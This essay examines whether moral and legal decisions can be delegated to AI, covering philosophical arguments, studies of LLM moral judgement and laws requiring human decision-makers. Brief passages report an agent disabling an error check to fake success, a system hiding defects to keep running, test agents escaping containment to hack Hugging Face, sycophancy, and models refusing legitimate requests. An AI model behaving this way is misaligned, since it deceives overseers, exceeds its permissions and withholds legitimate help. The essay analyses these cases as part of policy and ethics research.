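Hills thinks this difficulty is real but smaller than it looks, because a source only has to be right about the question at hand. Peter's case suggests a way to check this. He can sometimes see that a less obvious case is sexist once somebody explains why, so he can ask the women for their reasons in a sample of cases. If the reasons he can follow hold up, he can trust the women's judgement in the rest. He is also a counterexample to Weizenbaum's claim, made to McCarthy, that people do not need expert guidance on moral questions. The office could use the same method with a system that checks its letters to claimants for insulting language. Staff would read the system's reasons for 50 letters before relying on its verdicts about 5,000.

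This works because the staff broadly agree about what is insulting. It would not work for group-based suspicion, where informed people examine the same reasons and reach opposite conclusions. Sliwa herself says that nobody should expect to find a reliable source on a question that controversial, and that the same is true of disputed questions of any kind. An AI system's good record on settled cases would be weak evidence that it was right about a contested one.

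### What each argument rules out

None of these philosophers gives a reason to keep AI systems out of every step of ethical deliberation. Their arguments differ in how much they exclude, and in whether they would still apply to a machine that understood moral reasons as people do.

| Argument | What it rules out | If AI systems had moral understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Weizenbaum, from wisdom | All delegation of tasks that need wisdom, for now | Would lapse if the understanding amounted to wisdom |
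| Weizenbaum, from self-image | All delegation of certain dealings with people, however good the results | Would depend on whether people still felt like objects |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser | Delegation of grave moral decisions, unless the benefits outweigh the wrong | Would lapse |
| Hills | Only deference without understanding, and not always that | Would remain, because the user would still lack understanding |
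| Vallor | Only delegation that leaves people without enough practice | Would remain, and might become more urgent |
| Chang | Only delegation of the commitment in a hard choice | Would remain, because the machine's commitment would not be the user's |

Purves and his colleagues accept that their objection would lapse completely if an AI system could be an excellent moral agent, and they suggest that people might then be obliged to hand it all their moral decisions. Chang's argument explains why someone might still refuse. In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), she compares letting AI make our hard choices to becoming the person our parents want us to be. Even if the parents understood what makes a life good and chose a good one, the commitment to that life would be theirs rather than their child's.

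The arguments that would remain apply to delegating to people as well as to machines. If the benefits office paid a brilliant human ethicist to settle every question of fairness and signed her reports without reading them, its managers would understand no more, and get no more practice, than if an LLM had written them. The office also would not have committed itself to anything when it faced a hard choice.

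## How well AI systems make moral judgements

Suppose a manager at the benefits office asks an LLM whether it is fair to check claimants more often if they have recently moved, and the LLM answers that it is not. A researcher could not simply mark this answer right or wrong, because informed people disagree about the question.

### Measuring without an answer key

Most researchers measure how often a model agrees with people. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise existing tests for relying mainly on this measure. High agreement shows that a model's verdicts would seem normal to the people in the sample, but a majority can be wrong, and the researcher has to choose whose judgement counts. MedEthEx, an early system for advising doctors, learned from the verdicts of a single medical ethicist. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that it could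 not have learned from two ethicists who disagreed, because it needed one definite answer for each training case.

Correlation can also overstate how closely a model agrees with people. If people rate the wrongness of three acts at 2, 4 and 6 out of 10, and a model rates them at 4, 6 and 8, the ratings correlate perfectly even though the model is harsher every time. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites Grizzard and colleagues (2025), who found that agreement between models and people was weak once they looked beyond correlation.

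Other researchers ask readers how good a model's advice seems. Their answers show whether people would be inclined to follow the advice, but persuasive advice can still be bad.

Testing a model's consistency does not require knowing the right answer. If a model approves of a policy in one wording and condemns it in another, at least one of its answers is wrong. But a model can also be consistently wrong, as with legal texts.

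Experts can also score the reasoning instead of the verdict, by listing the considerations that a good answer should mention. This would catch an answer about the scoring tool that never mentions why people move. It is less useful for comparing two answers that mention the same considerations but weigh them differently and reach opposite conclusions.

### Advice that readers rate highly

Readers rate LLMs' moral advice very highly. Zhu and Lazar report that in a study by Dillion and colleagues (2025), an LLM rivalled an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. The usual expert in such comparisons is the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist", an advice column in the *New York Times*. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without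 knowing which came from GPT-4 and which from people. The philosopher Joshua May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that according to recent studies many ordinary people prefer an AI system's ethical reasoning to human reasoning, even to that in "The Ethicist".

Readers may be responding partly to the writing. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a pilot study that tried to limit this effect, using 20 dilemmas from the column. The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style, then asked people with experience of ethical decisions whose advice was more useful. Even this can't fully separate good judgement from good prose. According to Scientific American, Terwiesch, a co-author of one study comparing an LLM's advice with Appiah's, thinks it is hard to separate the appeal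 of an LLM's moral advice from the way it is delivered.

High ratings are therefore good evidence that an LLM can explain a moral position clearly. If the position is biased, a clear explanation makes the bias more dangerous because it is more likely to convince the manager who reads it.

### Doing nothing and answering "no"

In the first study of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for such biases by giving 22 realistic dilemmas to several LLMs and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The LLMs gave more altruistic answers than people did in dilemmas between self-interest and the common good. They also showed a stronger *omission bias*, a preference for doing nothing over acting, in dilemmas between the greatest overall benefit and a moral rule.

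A second study with 490 people confirmed the omission bias. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whichever action "no" implied, while people did not. A model with this bias might answer "no" when a manager asks whether the office should keep using address histories, and "no" again when she asks whether it should stop.

The bias towards "no" is a defect, since no moral theory makes the right action depend on how someone phrases the question. The omission bias is harder to assess. Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, and a model that gives this distinction more weight than most people do is not necessarily mistaken. But the bias could still distort the office's decision. The same LLM might advise against buying the scoring tool and, a year later, against switching it off, although doing nothing would leave claimants alone in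 the first case and continue to delay them in the second.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the option labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the moral preferences of LLMs could not be upheld, because the way researchers had presented the options had affected the results. The insurance experiments showed similar wording effects, but a moral question usually has no policy document or precedent to show which answer is wrong.

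LLMs can also favour whatever view the user seems to hold, a tendency called *sycophancy*. A manager who mentions that she likes the scoring tool might get a more favourable verdict than one who mentions her doubts. The office could check for this by asking twice, once as a supporter of the tool and once as a critic. If the verdict changes to match the stated opinion, it isn't independent evidence for the manager's view.

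### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025), the largest attempt to score moral reasoning itself, contains 1,000 scenarios. In some, a person asks for advice, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked. In others, an AI system must decide how to act, such as whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging the answers, each weighted from −3 (critically harmful to an answer) to +3 (critically important). An LLM checks which criteria an answer meets.

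Chiu and colleagues tested whether the criteria favoured one side of a dilemma. For 30 of the dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality analyses of about 500 words defending one conclusion, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The average scores were 0.53 and 0.55 out of a maximum of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that the criteria can reward sound reasoning without presupposing an answer. A low score does not imply bad reasoning, however, because even the experts' best work fell far short of the maximum.

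The researchers then scored the reasoning that 14 models produced before giving their final answers. On average, the models satisfied 81% of the criteria on avoiding illegal or harmful advice, 53% of those on identifying what mattered, and only 48% of those on how considerations bear on one another. A model's results in mathematics, programming and general reasoning tests did not predict how well it did on these criteria.

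One dilemma concerns an AI tutor that gives chess students instant feedback, although their coaches fear it may weaken their critical thinking. GPT-5-mini connected this fear to the students' chances in coming tournaments, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. The connection matters because weaker critical thinking could also make the students play worse, so relying on the tutor could harm both their independent thinking and their results, rather than trading one for the other. A test that recorded only whether each model approved of the tutor might have missed this difference between the models.

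The comparison may be unfair to some closed models, because their developers often release only a summary of the model's reasoning, which could leave out points the model considered.

Zhu and Lazar raise a different objection. The philosophers had to list everything a good analysis should cover, while the models had to write an analysis, and a good analysis need not mention everything. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the philosophers' task. For 100 of the dilemmas, they measured how much of the philosophers' list each model's own list contained, giving more weight to the more important criteria:

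| Model | Own list of criteria | Ordinary written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The models also listed many considerations that the philosophers had left out. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote the philosophers' criteria to be general, as the benchmark requires, the models' scores for ordinary answers rose by an average of 18.4 percentage points. Some of the models' apparent weakness in moral reasoning therefore came from flaws in the test.

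The results for the two small Llama models suggest a more cautious reading than Zhu and Lazar's. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at listing considerations but much worse at writing an analysis. Either small models are excellent at identifying what matters, or a long list will easily include most of what a philosopher would say. Either way, listing considerations is much easier than weighing them. An LLM is therefore well suited to helping the benefits office's managers notice what is at stake, but its list is little evidence about whether they should adopt its verdict.

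### Moral performance and moral competence

Haas and colleagues (2026), a group from Google DeepMind and several universities that includes May, argued in *Nature* that existing tests measure *moral performance*, producing morally appropriate answers, when they should measure *moral competence*, producing those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model trained on thousands of discussions of a famous dilemma can perform well by repeating the usual answer. An organisation needs competence from a model it relies on in cases nobody has discussed, such as a new way of allocating organs for transplant.

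As UAB Reporter describes the proposal, the researchers recommend several kinds of test:

- *New cases.* Testers should invent problems that models cannot have met in training, and design them so that a model cannot guess which answer the tester wants. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.
- *New wordings and formats.* Models have given opposite answers to the same question when they had to write a short reply instead of choosing from a list.
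- *Relevant and irrelevant changes.* Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, whereas it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. A competent model's answer should respond to the party and ignore the day.

The benefits office could build the last of these tests from its own files. It might ask an LLM whether to make an exception for a claimant who moved to escape a violent husband. It could then ask again, first giving a shorter commute as her reason for moving, and then changing only the month in which she moved. If the advice changed with the month, or stayed the same whatever her reason, the managers would know not to rely on it, even if they disagreed about which exceptions are right.

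Passing hundreds of such tests would not answer the objection of Purves and his colleagues, who think that acting for a reason requires an attitude towards that reason. But it would show that a model's answers depend on the right features of a case, which is what claimants need from it. May does not believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

### What newer models have improved

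LLMs have become better at finding the morally relevant facts in a crowded description. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people in two experiments. On standard cases from published collections, the models generally did better than non-experts, and GPT-4o scored significantly higher on four of five measures, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*. On new cases that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. The models had apparently done well on the standard cases largely because those cases included little besides the relevant facts.

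That gap seems to have narrowed. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes a later test in which his group asked models to pick out the relevant facts in 1,000 cases, then added irrelevant details, distracting remarks or a long chat transcript. Capable models picked out much the same facts with and without the distractions. Lazar admits that the test may be too easy, although a very small model failed it. He also points out that anyone who has reduced a real situation to 500 words has already noticed most of what matters. In the benefits office, the violent husband might be mentioned only in a caseworker's note from two years ago, or not in the file at all.

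A model can also identify the relevant facts and still let irrelevant ones affect its verdict. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30% even when the cases were fairly clear. Sensitivity to irrelevant detail has therefore diminished in one part of the task but persisted in another. The bias towards "no" may be disappearing, since GPT-4o already lacked it, but confirming this would require repeating Cheung and colleagues' experiment on 2026 models.

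Models also remain less coherent than their fluent explanations suggest. Lazar's group wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each set running from a less to a more desirable version of the same outcome. One set might describe charities that feed 10, 100 or 1,000 people. If a model sometimes prefers the charity that feeds 100 people to a new library, it should prefer the charity that feeds 1,000 to the same library at least as often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for keeping to this pattern, compared with 10% for a model that had learned only to predict text. Even the best models therefore failed quite often on comparisons much simpler than the office's. The models were more coherent on subjects that the group classified as close to those covered by their alignment training, which shapes their values and behaviour. Lazar suspects, but has not yet tested, that on other subjects they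 revert to the inconsistent preferences they had before that training.

### Differences between models and between cultures

Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, found that models tended to agree with people in clear cases. In ambiguous cases, most models gave uncertain answers, but a few large commercial models shared clear preferences. A manager who consulted three of these models might mistake their matching answers for independent confirmation and treat a disputed opinion as settled.

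On other questions, models from different companies behave very differently. Lazar's group asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose them, in cases where helping would harm nobody. The group also included requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly everything at similar rates. xAI's Grok made the opposite mistake and helped with many of the harmful requests too. Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two kinds of request apart, although every model was too inclined to defend bad rules. Lazar attributes this to training that teaches models to follow rules themselves, which also affects the advice they give. A model that habitually defends rules is a poor adviser for an office that wants to know whether its own rules are fair.

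Models also differ in whom they favour. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine LLMs on dilemmas involving people with different protected attributes. All nine models showed significant biases in this study, and the groups they preferred varied with the model and the dilemma.

People in different cultures also disagree about what is right, which Haas and colleagues call the problem of pluralism. They suggest that an international effort may be needed to develop separate tests for different cultures, and do not think a clever test can solve the problem. Existing tests draw on experts from a narrow range of countries. Of the experts who worked on *MoReBench*, 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, so a high score mostly shows that a model's answers cover the considerations that philosophers in those countries would raise. A benefits office in Greece or Poland could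 not assume that its claimants would raise the same ones.

### Deciding as a particular patient would

Some moral decisions can be checked against something like a correct answer, because the right choice depends largely on what one person wants. In their resuscitation experiment, Sim and colleagues compared the AI agent's decisions with those of the 15 people who had trained it. The agent ran on GPT-4o and used each person's stated goals, tolerance of pain and cost, and comments on its earlier decisions. Participants recorded their own choice in each imagined situation before seeing the agent's.

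The 86.7% agreement overstates how well the agent predicted participants' own choices. Participants said that 65 of its 75 decisions matched what they wanted, but in nine of those cases they had chosen the opposite before reading its explanation. The agent matched their original choices in 56 cases (75%), only somewhat better than relatives, who judge patients' wishes correctly in about two-thirds of cases. A simple rule that ignored participants' values would have matched 53, by choosing resuscitation in the two situations with the best outlook and refusing it in the other three. Nobody could have been sure of that rule in advance, but its result suggests that the agent learned little about how participants differed.

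The agent did worst when the participants imagined being bedbound after chemotherapy. Twelve of the 15 refused resuscitation, but the agent chose it for five of them. Of the three who wanted it, the agent refused it for two. Most of the five then accepted the agent's decision. They may have found a good reason to change their minds, or they may have given up a sincere wish because the explanation was fluent. A real patient who needed the agent would be unconscious and unable to reconsider, so the 75% is the better guide to how it would perform.

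The participants disagreed about how much to let the agent decide. One woman preferred it to doctors, who she believed were legally required to attempt resuscitation, and to relatives who "want you to live no matter what". Another hoped it would spare her children the guilt of deciding. A man whose mother had wanted a quiet death recalled that he had panicked in her last hours and told the doctor the wrong thing. People with such worries valued the agent mainly because it would repeat what they had said when they were calm.

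Other participants would let the agent represent them but not make the final decision. One trusted it because she had trained it, but wanted another person to witness the process. She said her confidence would depend on how often, how thoroughly and how recently she had tested it. Another said that families would still expect doctors to consult them, regardless of what was on record. A third would trust only a doctor. One man agreed with the agent in four of the five situations but still thought that a decision about life support was too painful for a machine to make.

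## Where law requires an answerable human decision-maker

Laws sometimes reserve a decision for a person who is *answerable* for it, much as the participants would not let the resuscitation agent make the final decision.

### What answerability involves

If the benefits office holds up a woman's claim by mistake and she falls behind on her rent, she may want an explanation, compensation, and some assurance that it will not happen again. An answerable official has to give reasons and can face a penalty or lose their job.

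An official's explanation of a decision commits the office. If the official tells a claimant that the office held her claim because two payslips conflicted, she can ask a court to look at the payslips, and the next claimant can demand the same treatment. An LLM can also write reasons, and may write them more clearly than a tired official, but its explanation has this effect only if the office has to stand by it.

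Penalties are harder to apply to a machine than to a person. In *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, DeBardeleben (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the simulation finish by switching off the check that reveals an error. A scientist who did this would risk her career, which gives her a reason not to. The agent has no career or anything else at stake when it chooses, even though engineers can retrain it or shut it down afterwards.

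DeBardeleben doubts that we should give AI systems something to lose, because a system that wanted to keep running might hide its defects. He also accepts that people fail constantly and that many AI systems will outperform them. This weakens the argument that a person should decide because a person can be penalised, since fear of punishment is only one way to make a decision-maker careful. If a system made fewer mistakes without that fear, deterrence would be a poor reason to prefer a person. A victim might still want somebody to be penalised for what happened to her.

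The office could switch off its scoring tool in an afternoon, much faster than it could dismiss an official. But the managers who chose the tool would keep their jobs and might buy another like it, so claimants who want a different policy need a way to remove the managers.

An answerable party need not be human. Companies give reasons in court, pay fines and lose licences. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering the legal status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous robots, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. Such a robot could pay compensation from an insurance fund, but its owner would presumably have to pay into the fund and might use the robot's legal status to limit their own liability to victims.

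### Responsibility gaps

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn from experience create a *responsibility gap*. We normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen. Matthias thought that blaming either of them would be unjust, and that society must therefore either stop using such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for the harm they do.

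Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could say they had warned the army that it might choose its own targets, and the commander could say he did not choose this one. Nobody could meaningfully punish the weapon, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

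The usual reply is that the law can decide who is responsible. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website. A legislature can also make a developer pay compensation without proof of carelessness, and EU countries must have such rules for defective software by 9 December 2026. The rules cover injuries, damaged property and lost data but not purely financial losses, so a claimant could not use them against the supplier merely because her rent money was late.

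Legal responsibility determines who pays, but it does not show that anyone deserves blame. This may be enough for the benefits office, which can compensate the woman and correct the error even if nobody was at fault. It is less satisfactory for a war crime, where we want to punish someone who is guilty. A commander who could not have foreseen the bombing is not guilty just because a statute makes him responsible. Sparrow's argument is therefore strongest for decisions where a wrong choice would be a serious crime.

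In practice, the responsibility gap is often smaller than it looks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. DeBardeleben notes that no human individually directed the roughly 17,600 actions. But OpenAI had told the agents to attempt advanced hacking, had made them less likely to refuse, and had relied on containment that failed. Matthias would have trouble finding a gap here, because people made all three choices and could have foreseen some danger.

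DeBardeleben thinks the legal reply is partly right, but points out that liability may come only after the damage is done. Organisations have to turn liability into precautions, for example by never letting the process that proposes an action be the only one to approve and audit it. Lawmakers must also choose the right person to hold responsible, because it is easy to blame a reviewer who had no real power to change the result.

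### The rule against delegating further

A legislature that gives a power to a minister or an agency has chosen who should use it. Courts therefore presume that the chosen body may not pass the power on, a rule that lawyers know by the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate". A commentary on Mondaq, a legal news site, explains how Canadian courts apply it. They ask:

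1. Does the task involve a significant degree of discretion or independent judgement? If it is purely administrative, the rule does not apply.
2. If it does involve discretion, does a statute allow the body to pass it on, either expressly or by implication?
3. If so, are there standards or conditions to guide whoever receives the power? Without them, the delegation is still improper.

In 1958, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a Montreal by-law that made restaurant permits depend on the approval of the director of police, because it gave him no criteria for deciding.

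If the benefits office were in Canada, it could probably let software sort claims by date or apply a cut-off its managers had chosen. Choosing the cut-off clearly takes discretion, so if the managers kept the supplier's default, the office would need statutory authority to let the supplier decide how many honest people must wait. The score is a harder case, because software calculates it mechanically but the calculation is based on the designers' judgements.

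The test would produce the same results if the office gave these tasks to a human contractor, so it protects the legislature's choice of decision-maker rather than human decision-making in itself.

British courts recognise a large exception to the rule that decision-makers must exercise their powers personally. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal accepted that officials may take decisions in a minister's name, because no minister could make thousands of decisions personally and ministers must answer to Parliament for what their officials do. The court added that a minister would also have to answer for giving important work to an official too junior to do it competently. A minister could answer for software in the same way. If judges extended the exception to AI, the same reasoning would make a minister answer for relying on a system that could not do the work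 competently.

### An arbitration award with invented authorities

The Quebec Superior Court applied the rule to AI in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). A care home claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars from a public health body for a period when it had places available but received no payment. Its contract required written notice of a dispute within 90 days, but the notice came almost three years after the health body's final refusal. In August 2025, the arbitrator, whom the parties had to choose from an agreed list of ten, dismissed the claim as too late.

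His reasoning relied on one legal article and four earlier rulings. Nobody could find the article, and the rulings did not exist.

In April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award because the arbitrator had not followed the procedure the parties had agreed to, and ordered them to choose a new arbitrator. Quebec courts may not overturn an award merely because the arbitrator got the law wrong. Sheehan also rejected the care home's argument that the 90-day limit was unlawful, partly because a higher court had upheld a similar requirement. The arbitrator's conclusion may therefore have been correct.

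Sheehan gave four reasons why an arbitrator must write his own decision:

- The parties chose him, and are entitled to his judgement.
- A decision-maker often discovers that his first impression was wrong only when he tries to write down reasons for it.
- An arbitrator must keep his deliberations secret, so that the award reflects his opinion and nobody else's.
- The public has to be able to trust arbitration.

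Under the judgment, arbitrators may not delegate the decision or the writing of its reasons. They may use researchers, clerks, translation and citation help, and notes from the parties' lawyers, as long as they remain responsible for the drafting. Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool. He added that an award would not necessarily fail because it contained false references or was drafted with AI help, for instance if the use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. Mondaq's commentary interprets the case more strictly, as a clear rule that no adjudicator may leave the drafting of a decision to AI.

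Sheehan had no direct evidence of how the arbitrator had used AI. He inferred that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result, because every citation supporting the award was fictitious. That inference is fair in a civil case, where the standard of proof is more likely than not. But an arbitrator who had reached his own conclusion and then asked a chatbot for cases to support it would have left the same evidence. An arbitrator who let a better system write everything might leave no evidence, because its citations would be real, so courts that rely on fake citations to detect delegation will mostly catch people who do not check their work.

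Some of Sheehan's remarks about AI are also doubtful. He wrote that computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result, which describes LLMs poorly. His four reasons do not depend on this claim, since even a brilliant system would not be the arbitrator whom the parties chose.

California has since enacted a stricter rule, SB 574, on 30 September 2026. It bars lawyers from delegating the practice of law to generative AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). ComplexDiscovery quotes its rule for arbitrators, who "shall not delegate any part of their decision-making process" to such a tool. That rule was still in the bill when it went to the governor, according to the law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*.

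The words "any part" may cause problems for the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which drafts an award that a human arbitrator then reviews, edits and signs. The association expects it to shorten a small construction case without live witnesses from 60–75 days to 30–45. Daily Journal's *AI in ADR* argued that the bill, as it then stood, would make the service virtually unusable. However, an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee shows that the January 2026 version also made arbitrators responsible for the whole award even if they had used AI "to assist with the decision-making process". The bill's drafters evidently expected arbitrators to get some help from AI, so courts may have to decide whether producing a full draft still counts as help.

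### What different laws reserve to people

**Individual decisions.** Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights and interests. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view, and contest the decision. In the SCHUFA case on credit scores, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a company cannot avoid the article simply by leaving the last step to someone else who draws strongly on the score.

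The benefits office's plan probably falls under Article 22, because the score alone decides who must wait, and a claimant who waits may miss a rent payment. She has no contract with the office, and someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. The office would therefore need a law that authorises the checks and protects claimants.

But Article 22 covers only decisions about particular people, so it does not stop an organisation from letting an AI system write the general policy. An office could accept an LLM's answer on how many honest claimants to delay, and still comply with Article 22 if a caseworker properly considered each claim before holding it. The value judgement that affects every claimant would then be less protected than each decision applying it.

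**Judging.** Italy's Law 132/2025 has been in force since 10 October 2025. When courts use AI, Article 15 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings, with no exception for consent or routine cases. AI can still help to organise the courts and simplify their work. Article 14 lets public bodies use AI to support their decisions, but makes a person solely responsible for the outcome.

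The Italian rule covers three of the four parts of a decision, leaving out only the choice of criterion, which mostly belongs to parliament. But it is unclear how much a judge may rely on an AI system. If she asks an LLM what "preparatory task" means, finds its argument convincing and adopts it, she has arguably still made the decision herself.

**Firing and discipline.** California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", applies from 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, called it the first law of its kind in the United States. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If the employer "primarily relies" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision,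 using the system's data or other evidence such as personnel files and witness interviews. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

Suppose a warehouse system scores workers on speed and recommends dismissing anyone below 40. A manager who dismisses Ana because she scored 38 breaks the law. If he checks her records and finds that she was slow because her scanner was broken, he must disregard the score. If the records show that she really was slow, he can dismiss her, even though the system chose both the criterion and the cut-off. The Act does not define "primarily relies", so an employer might also claim that the score was only one of several factors.

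The Act is narrower than the bill of the same name that the governor vetoed in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes the vetoed bill as covering hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions. According to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), the civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a union can waive the Act's protections in a collective agreement. The waiver suggests that legislators saw human review as a protection workers may bargain away rather than a requirement for every dismissal.

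**Senior managers and directors.** Finance and company law mostly require a human to be responsible for decisions, but not to make them all personally. Under Britain's senior managers regime, a bank must state which senior manager is responsible for each important area. The regulator can punish that manager if the bank breaks the rules in her area and she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. She may delegate, but must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee the work effectively. A bank can therefore let a model approve loans, but must still name a person as the senior manager for lending.

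Directors may rely on others, but only within limits. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement and reasonable care, and Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), an Australian court found that the directors of the Centro property group had breached their duties by approving accounts that listed well over a billion dollars of short-term debt as long-term. The managers and auditors had also missed the error, but the court held that directors must read and understand the accounts for themselves. A court that followed this reasoning would be unlikely to excuse a board that approved an AI system's risk report without understanding it.

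| Law | What a person must do | What AI may still do | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in decisions that significantly affect someone, unless an exception applies | Propose general policies, inform decisions, or decide alone under an exception | Applied since 2018 |
| Italy, Law 132/2025 | Interpret and apply the law, assess the evidence and issue the ruling | Support the work of judges and courts | In force since October 2025 |
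| California, SB 947 | Corroborate dismissals and discipline that rely primarily on a system | Supply the main basis for the decision | Enacted, applies from July 2027 |
| California, SB 574 | Carry out every part of an arbitrator's decision-making | Help in ways that do not amount to delegation | Enacted September 2026 |
| British senior managers regime | Answer for an area and oversee it | Make individual decisions | In force since 2016 |
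| British directors' duties | Exercise independent judgement and reasonable care | Inform the board and carry out its policies | In force |

### What a legislature can change

These laws show which decisions legislators currently want people to make. They are weak evidence that only people should make those decisions, because legislators elsewhere have chosen differently.

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act lists automation as one way an authority can make a decision. Germany allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion, which is close to the Canadian test. Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general prohibition with a system that permits most automated decisions as long as people can challenge them and get human intervention. The stricter limits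 now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

In Australia, whether a decision requires a human mental process can depend on the statute. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum by a certain date. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. The third thought the law should adapt to automation. Australia's social security law, however, has long allowed computer programs to make decisions, and treats each one as a decision of the senior official in charge.

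A legislature can have the power to authorise automation and still use it unwisely. Some reasons for a legal bar will also last longer than others. Reasons based only on software's mistakes will weaken as software improves, but Sheehan's point that the parties were entitled to the arbitrator they chose would still apply, unless they chose a machine. Someone contesting a decision also needs a person or body with the power to reverse it, even if most decisions are accurate.

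### Whether value choices need a public mandate

Some people think legislators should not let AI systems make certain choices, even with good safeguards. They argue that AI systems lack the democratic mandate to make these choices, even if they would choose well. For example, deciding how many honest claimants to delay for each fraud caught is a choice between people's interests, and in a democracy the people who must live with that choice should control who makes it. Voters can remove a government that delays too many people, but they cannot vote out an LLM or the company that trained it.

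However, unelected bodies already make many choices of this kind. Britain's Health and Safety Executive chose the yearly risk of death at which a job becomes intolerable. The EU's treaties require the European Central Bank to keep prices stable, but the bank itself defined this as 2% inflation, which affects savers and borrowers across the euro area. If these bodies act legitimately, a value choice does not have to come directly from an elected official.

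Defenders of the democratic argument can reply that an agency still has an indirect mandate. Elected legislators created it and can amend its powers, ministers appoint its leaders, and courts can review what it does. Justice Kagan relied on a similar link to voters when she defended agencies in *Loper Bright*. The link can be very weak, since changing the European Central Bank's mandate would normally require every EU country to agree. If a mandate can pass from voters through several institutions, a legislature could also extend it to an AI system by statute.

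How much this would matter depends on what the statute left open. If parliament fixed how many honest claimants the office may delay for each fraud it stops, an AI system could adjust the cut-off every week to stay within that limit. If parliament told the system only to set a "fair" cut-off, the system would also have to judge how many delays are acceptable for each fraud stopped.

An agency given the same vague instruction would also choose the value. But it could hold hearings and publish its reasons, and a minister could question its leaders and perhaps replace them. A statute could impose some of the same conditions on an AI system by requiring the office to publish each proposed cut-off, consult claimants, and renew parliament's approval every two years. It would also have to stop the supplier from updating the model without permission, since an update could change the meaning of "fair".

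## When delegation gives better decisions

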